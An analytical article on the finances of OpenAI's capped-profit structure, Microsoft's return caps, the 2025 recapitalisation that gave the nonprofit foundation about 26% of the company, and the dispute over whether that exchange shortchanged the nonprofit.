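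The nonprofit's residual claim behaves much like a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. An option's owner gains from a very good outcome but loses nothing more when a bad outcome gets worse, so uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If OpenAI earns nothing instead of $157 billion, the nonprofit loses only the $2.8 billion it would have received. Microsoft loses $81.3 billion, and the cap prevents it from making up the loss when profits are enormous.

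Uncertainty has this effect only when the possible profits fall in different layers. An even chance of $57 billion or $257 billion leaves Microsoft's average payment at $81.3 billion, because both outcomes fall in the 49% layer. Levine's shortcut would work well for a company whose plausible profits were that close together, but OpenAI's range was much wider. It was losing billions of dollars a year while telling investors that its product might change the role of money.

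Some estimates of the upside far exceed $1 trillion. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, quotes Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would then get less than 1% and the nonprofit nearly all the rest. Nobody has a reliable probability for that outcome, and a small change in the estimate changes the value of the nonprofit's claim by hundreds of billions of dollars. But the case for the nonprofit doesn't depend on it. The even bet in the table, which tops out at $314 billion, already makes the nonprofit's claim more than eight times as valuable as the certain forecast does.

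Goldman could have used the same arithmetic to make a better argument than one based on astronomical profits. It could have accepted the average of $157 billion and argued only that the outcomes were widely spread. But this would have been awkward for others on OpenAI's side, because in the last case the average payment to employees and other investors drops from $72.9 billion to about $20 billion, and the nonprofit gains what they and Microsoft lose.

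Levine acknowledged a separate problem with timing in the column's footnotes, where he says that he is moving between profits and the present value of future profits, "which introduces some error", and tells readers not to worry too much about it. The error can be large. If all the profit arrived in ten years and investors discounted it at 10% a year, profit worth $157 billion today would be about $407 billion when it came, far above the point where Microsoft's assumed cap takes effect. Microsoft's claim would then be worth about $53 billion in today's money and the nonprofit's about $54 billion, even with no uncertainty (again, not Levine's calculation).

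### The real caps

Levine said repeatedly that he had no idea what Microsoft's cap was, and he suspected that it might have several, since it had invested in stages. Musk's lawsuit showed that he was right about the stages. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers with these terms:

| Investment | Highest return | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2019 | 20 times | $20 billion |
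| $2 billion in 2021 | 6 times | $12 billion |
| $10 billion in 2023 | 6 times, rising 20% a year | $60 billion at first |

These add up to $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion. Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Microsoft's terms look generous, but the total matches Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The falling multiples also fit OpenAI's 2019 statement, preserved in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that it expected later rounds to have lower caps as it made progress.

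Levine's assumed cap was therefore about 50% higher than the actual starting cap of $92 billion. His 51.8% figure still holds, because Microsoft's $81.3 billion in that example is below the actual cap. At $1 trillion of profit, Microsoft's share would be 9.2% rather than 13.75%. If Microsoft kept collecting 49% until it reached $92 billion, its payments would stop at a total profit of about $179 billion rather than $272 billion.

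The nonprofit would not have received everything above $179 billion, because other investors and employees still had targets to reach. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target under the 2023 agreement. The filing that Heath quotes puts the investors' total at $261 billion. Levine's $272 billion lies between the two, partly by luck, since he had overestimated Microsoft's cap and assumed that everyone else would reach their targets at the same time. So Mowshowitz, who treated Levine's illustrative number as an estimate, had roughly the right threshold.

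The nonprofit had its own target within the $275 billion. The agreement valued its contribution of intellectual property at $60.8 million and allowed it 100 times that, or $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of the total. Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times more important than the nonprofit's. His comparison covers only the first $275 billion of profit. With $1 trillion of profit and no increase in the targets, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion, almost the same as under Levine's assumptions.

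But the targets did increase. A footnote in Microsoft's January 2023 board memo described a 20% annual rise from 2025, according to GeekWire's report of testimony by Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive. The press had reported the same rise earlier. Heath's filing applies it to the 2023 investment, while Luciano-Adams applies it to the whole $92 billion. After four years, Microsoft's cap would be about $156 billion by the filing's account and $191 billion by Luciano-Adams's.

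Schizer testified that the increases for investors would come out of the nonprofit's residual. If the full $275 billion grew by 20% a year and OpenAI paid nothing out, the targets would reach about $985 billion after seven years and absorb nearly all of a $1 trillion profit. A long wait for profits favours the nonprofit if the caps are fixed, as the discounting example shows, but it favours the investors if the caps grow by 20% a year, because that is faster than most investors would discount the money.

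Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email that the first cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling computing power to OpenAI through its cloud business, Azure. OpenAI pays for computing before it has any profit to divide, so this income does not pass through the waterfall and is not capped.

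An investor's target was also a maximum rather than a forecast. Court documents gave the University of Michigan's $20 million investment a target of $2 billion, which was the most Michigan could receive under the waterfall. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* describes that amount as what the stake is now worth. When Musk's lawyer wrote out Microsoft's $92 billion figure for the court to see, Nadella objected that he should also write "zero" or "negative".

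Musk lost the case, and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. By then the recapitalisation had replaced the waterfall. Siegler notes that Microsoft's agreed stake was 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted it. Under the original $92 billion cap, Microsoft would have received that percentage of OpenAI's lifetime profits if they had totalled about $283 billion.

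## Judging the conversion: what the nonprofit gave up and what it received

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its residual claim for about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Judging the exchange means deciding whether OpenAI needed to convert, whom the nonprofit's directors were bargaining for, how much control they kept and what the old claim was worth. Levine's columns bear on the first three questions, and his 2024 arithmetic became a starting point for the argument over the claim's value.

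### Why OpenAI wanted to convert

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it agreed to complete its conversion within two years. If it missed the deadline, the investors could ask for their money back, according to *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Levine also pointed out that October that nobody could price OpenAI's new shares without first pricing Microsoft's layered claim.

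Neither problem would have mattered much if OpenAI could have funded itself from its revenue, but it could not. Levine's *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals* explains how it was trying to raise money instead. "The essence of finance is time travel," Levine writes. In his example, a manufacturer with a good record can borrow at about 8% interest against the widgets it will sell later, because the bank has people who understand widgets. He calls tech startups an extreme version of this. Their founders promise to transform human life, assume that they can turn this into money, and raise the money now. According to OODA Loop's summary of the column, Altman was trying to raise more than $1 trillion this way.

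A cap on returns does little harm to the bank, whose interest rate is already a kind of cap. It matters far more to an investor who expects most such bets to fail. An investment that pays either six times the money or nothing loses money on average if its chance of success is below one in six (this calculation is not Levine's). OpenAI's founders had not expected to need this much capital. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* says that AI companies in the early 2010s underestimated how much computing power they would need, and that DeepMind sold itself to Google when it had the same problem.

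Mowshowitz, in thezvi, accepts that new investors might refuse a cap but sees no reason to lift it for existing investors. He also doubts that anyone who invested at a valuation below $200 billion would demand a refund when the company was worth $500 billion. He is probably right about the refunds, but some investors had not yet paid the money they had promised. SoftBank approved a $22.5 billion investment on condition that OpenAI finish restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, which Microsoft was unlikely to give without getting something in return.

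### Whom the board had to serve

On 10 February 2025 Musk offered the nonprofit $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Levine's column the next day, *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, begins with Musk's purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion in 2022. Levine notes that many Twitter employees and users were sad about the sale, but the company's directors and bankers had to decide only whether shareholders could do better elsewhere, and they concluded that shareholders couldn't.

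OpenAI's directors had a duty to a mission meant to benefit humanity and had no shareholders to enrich, so they could turn down the highest bidder if they thought that bidder would serve the mission worse. They would find it harder to justify selling the same thing to a friendlier buyer for much less, because the charity would have less to spend on its mission.

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that anyone could put a price on giving up control. If AGI were five years away, he said, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money", and everyone would be either on the beach drinking piña coladas or dead. He expected litigation. Buyers of ordinary companies typically pay 20% to 30% extra for control, and sometimes as much as 70% of the company's value, according to Obsolete's version of the article on Musk's bid. OpenAI was then reportedly discussing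 a valuation of up to $300 billion, at which the typical premium for control alone would be $60 billion to $90 billion (not Levine's calculation). The nonprofit's claim on profits would add to that, so Musk's offer was not obviously generous.

Musk's bid was well above the figures people had been discussing, one of which was $40 billion. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, said in *Emergency pod* that most people saw the bid as "a game of chess". On that view, Musk wanted to force OpenAI to pay closer to $100 billion so that a conversion would not be cheap. She also pointed out that OpenAI had so far proposed to pay the nonprofit only in stock of the new company.

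The board rejected the offer and said that OpenAI was not for sale. Musk's offer also contradicted his argument in court that nobody could sell OpenAI's assets for private gain, and Big Technology reported that OpenAI's lawyers pointed this out. But the board's answer was awkward for OpenAI too, because under its plan at the time the nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares.

### The change of plan in May 2025

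Early in May, Altman told employees that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, thought investors might be the happiest with the news, because OpenAI also appeared to be dropping its cap on their returns, which was 100 times the investment. Levine titled his column that day *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. The change was only partial under his simple model, which separates the nonprofit's control from the investors' claims on profit. Those claims would become ordinary shares, but a charity would still choose the directors.

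Because the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI now had to compensate it mainly for its residual claim. A buyer owes a premium for control only if the seller gives it up, so Musk's bid was no longer a direct benchmark.

Fortune (2025) doubted that the nonprofit's control would last. Altman had said that building AGI would cost trillions of dollars, and investors would presumably want shares in return. Fortune asked what would protect the nonprofit's position as the company issued more shares, and whether the nonprofit could influence daily decisions at all.

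In October 2024 Money Stuff quoted a report in The Information that the nonprofit would own "at least a 25% stake". A year later, after Musk's bid and long talks with two attorneys general, it received 26%. The pressure on OpenAI got the nonprofit much more control than the original plan had offered, but apparently very little extra equity.

### The terms of October 2025

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the completed recapitalisation on 28 October. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, worth $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, Fortune (2025) reported. That left about 47% for employees and other investors. The main changes were these:

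| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's profits | 2% of one layer and everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| Microsoft's profits | Up to 75% of a layer, but capped | About 27% of the shares, with no cap |
| Firing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board could do it | The PBC's board decides, and the foundation can replace that board |
| The company's duties | The mission came before profit | The mission alone counts on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance it with returns |
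| Declaring AGI | The nonprofit's board decided, and Microsoft's licences then ended | An independent panel must confirm it, and Microsoft's rights cover later models |

The last row means that the nonprofit gave up its power to cut off its largest investor, which is easy to overlook in an argument about percentages.

The warrant entitles the foundation to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no amount. A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 16.6% a year (not OpenAI's figure). OpenAI says the warrant and the shares together position the foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. That claim depends partly on the warrant, since Microsoft started with slightly more shares.

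The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions that thezvi describes. The foundation alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors. Its safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and under the California agreement the committee may not consider shareholder returns or competitive pressure. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, and within a year a second foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation must approve any change to the PBC's mission and must give California 21 days' notice before doing so.

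These powers are more specific than those the nonprofit had in 2023. Mowshowitz had expected worse and thought the provisions had "real teeth", but he would have liked the foundation to be able to fire the chief executive directly, since going through a second board takes time in an emergency. The two boards also had nearly the same members when the deal closed, so most of the foundation's directors were, for the moment, supervising a board they sat on. Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, could attend PBC board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

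The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, worried about the definition of "safety and security". If OpenAI classified pricing, partnerships and release dates as ordinary business, directors could weigh shareholders' interests in most of what the company did. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board arguably tried to do so when it fired Altman, but its failure supports Weissman's conclusion.

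### What the old claim would have paid

Levine's assumed waterfall gives one way to check the price. The nonprofit would have received 2% of profits between $17.5 billion and $272 billion, and everything above that. The table sets this against 26% of all profits (the comparison is not Levine's):

| OpenAI's lifetime profit | Old claim | 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $3 billion | $41 billion |
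| $272 billion | $5 billion | $71 billion |
| $360 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $500 billion | $233 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $733 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit's new shares are better than its old claim only if OpenAI's lifetime profits stay below about $360 billion. Investors valued the company at $500 billion, so this looks like a bad trade for the nonprofit.

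But anyone judging the conversion in 2025 had to consider a range of possible profits. The previous section's three forecasts all average $157 billion. The old claim is worth $3 billion under the least uncertain forecast and $115 billion under the most uncertain, while a 26% share is worth $41 billion under all three. So two people who agree on OpenAI's average profit can disagree about whether the nonprofit gained or lost.

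The comparison makes the old claim look too valuable in two ways. It leaves out investors who joined after the waterfall was drawn up, some of them apparently without caps, who would have taken part of the profit that the table gives to the nonprofit. It also leaves out the growth due in the real caps. If the $275 billion of targets described at Musk's trial had risen by 20% a year for seven years with nothing paid out, the break-even point would have moved from about $360 billion to about $1.3 trillion. The comparison also omits the warrant, which favours the new shares but pays only after enormous growth, and the value of control, including the power over Microsoft's licences.

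### The argument over "theft"

Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history. He starts his argument, in thezvi, from Levine's $272 billion threshold. OpenAI hoped to go public at a $1 trillion valuation, and he thinks most of the money it might ever make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion. Nearly all of that money would have gone to the nonprofit. He recalls Brockman's promise that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. He puts the loss at more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for more than $500 billion.

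Mowshowitz's lower estimate of the nonprofit's loss, $250 billion, is possible, but only if its old claim was worth most of the company. The foundation received $130 billion, so the claim would have to have been worth $380 billion, or 76% of a company valued at $500 billion. His higher estimate, $500 billion, would put the old claim at $630 billion, more than the entire company. Mowshowitz makes neither calculation himself. He first thought that the $500 billion valuation left out the nonprofit's share, and he later corrected this. His higher estimate is now possible only if investors were undervaluing OpenAI, as he evidently believes. At $1 trillion of profit, the table shows a loss of $473 billion.

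He also thinks that $272 billion was too low, even in 2024, and that new investors had since raised the threshold. A higher threshold weakens his case because it leaves less for the nonprofit. He still considers it obvious that before the deal, most future profits belonged to the nonprofit.

Levine's argument about Microsoft is weaker because he misreads its earlier 32.5% stake. OpenAI's figure excludes recent funding, not the nonprofit, so the fall to 27% can reflect the sale of new shares. Levine treats the 32.5% as a share of the company excluding the nonprofit, calculates that Microsoft should have ended up with 24%, and suspects that it took the other three percentage points from the foundation.

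One reply to Mowshowitz is that the profits may never arrive. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The losses are a good reason to doubt any particular forecast, but a weaker defence of the price, because uncertainty made the residual claim more valuable relative to ordinary shares. The foundation does gain something it can use sooner, though. It might have waited decades for the caps to fill under the old terms, but Altman says it can now spend money relatively quickly, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience".

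A reader of Mowshowitz's post made a better reply, arguing that without the conversion OpenAI would have been "half doomed" and its nonprofit's claim worth less than 26% of a normal company. Suppose OpenAI either earns $1 trillion or earns nothing. If it succeeds, the foundation's old claim pays $733 billion and its new one $260 billion, so the foundation gains only if conversion makes success more than about 2.8 times as likely (neither Mowshowitz nor the reader made this calculation). An effect that large isn't absurd for a company that depends on outside money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that OpenAI completed the round in April 2026, and that $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depended on a share listing or a technical milestone. In July, Hoffman's *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (2026) described a $250 billion guarantee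 from the chipmaker Nvidia that let OpenAI lease a data centre despite lacking an investment-grade credit rating.

Mowshowitz suggested an alternative, which was to let new investors in without caps and keep the caps on existing investors. The later fundraising does not show that this would have failed. Microsoft's layered claim would have remained, along with the pricing problem Levine had identified, but a difficult valuation might have cost the nonprofit less than giving up its residual.

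New investment also dilutes the foundation's stake. If the April valuation of $852 billion includes the whole $122 billion, and the foundation bought no new shares, its 26% fell to about 22% (not a published figure). The stake's value would still have risen to about $190 billion. The nonprofit's old claim had no fixed percentage, but new investors would have reduced it too, by taking profits ahead of the nonprofit.

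The remaining defence is that control matters more than money. Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying the control provisions matter more than the foundation's share of the profits if they last and the foundation uses them wisely. But he expects constant pressure to weaken them, and thinks giving up financial rights tends to lead to giving up control. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits formed to oppose the conversion, asked whether OpenAI had created a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* adds that most of the fortune exists on paper. One early round of grants came to $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the stake's value.

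### The verdict and the delayed listing

Musk's lawsuit ended without a decision on whether the founders had broken a charitable promise. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit.

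Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December there was no report of a ruling. The case does not bind the attorneys general. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's statements that the recapitalisation was fair and that it had disclosed everything relevant, and the state kept its right to act.

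OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had advised opposite sides in the negotiation over Microsoft's stake, were leading the IPO together. Altman later said the IPO would not happen in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

In *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade*, Levine (2026) had suggested that Altman could also make money by launching an AI tool for a line of business such as tax planning, then smirking ruefully on financial television when someone asks whether it will put advisers out of work. Judging by the title, the profit would come from trading on the alarm.

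In November, OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On the same assumptions about dilution, the foundation's shares would be worth about $275 billion, more than twice their value at the recapitalisation. Under Levine's old waterfall, a $1.25 trillion valuation would give the nonprofit more than $980 billion. But the investors who set that price were buying uncapped shares, and nobody knows what they would have paid for capped ones.
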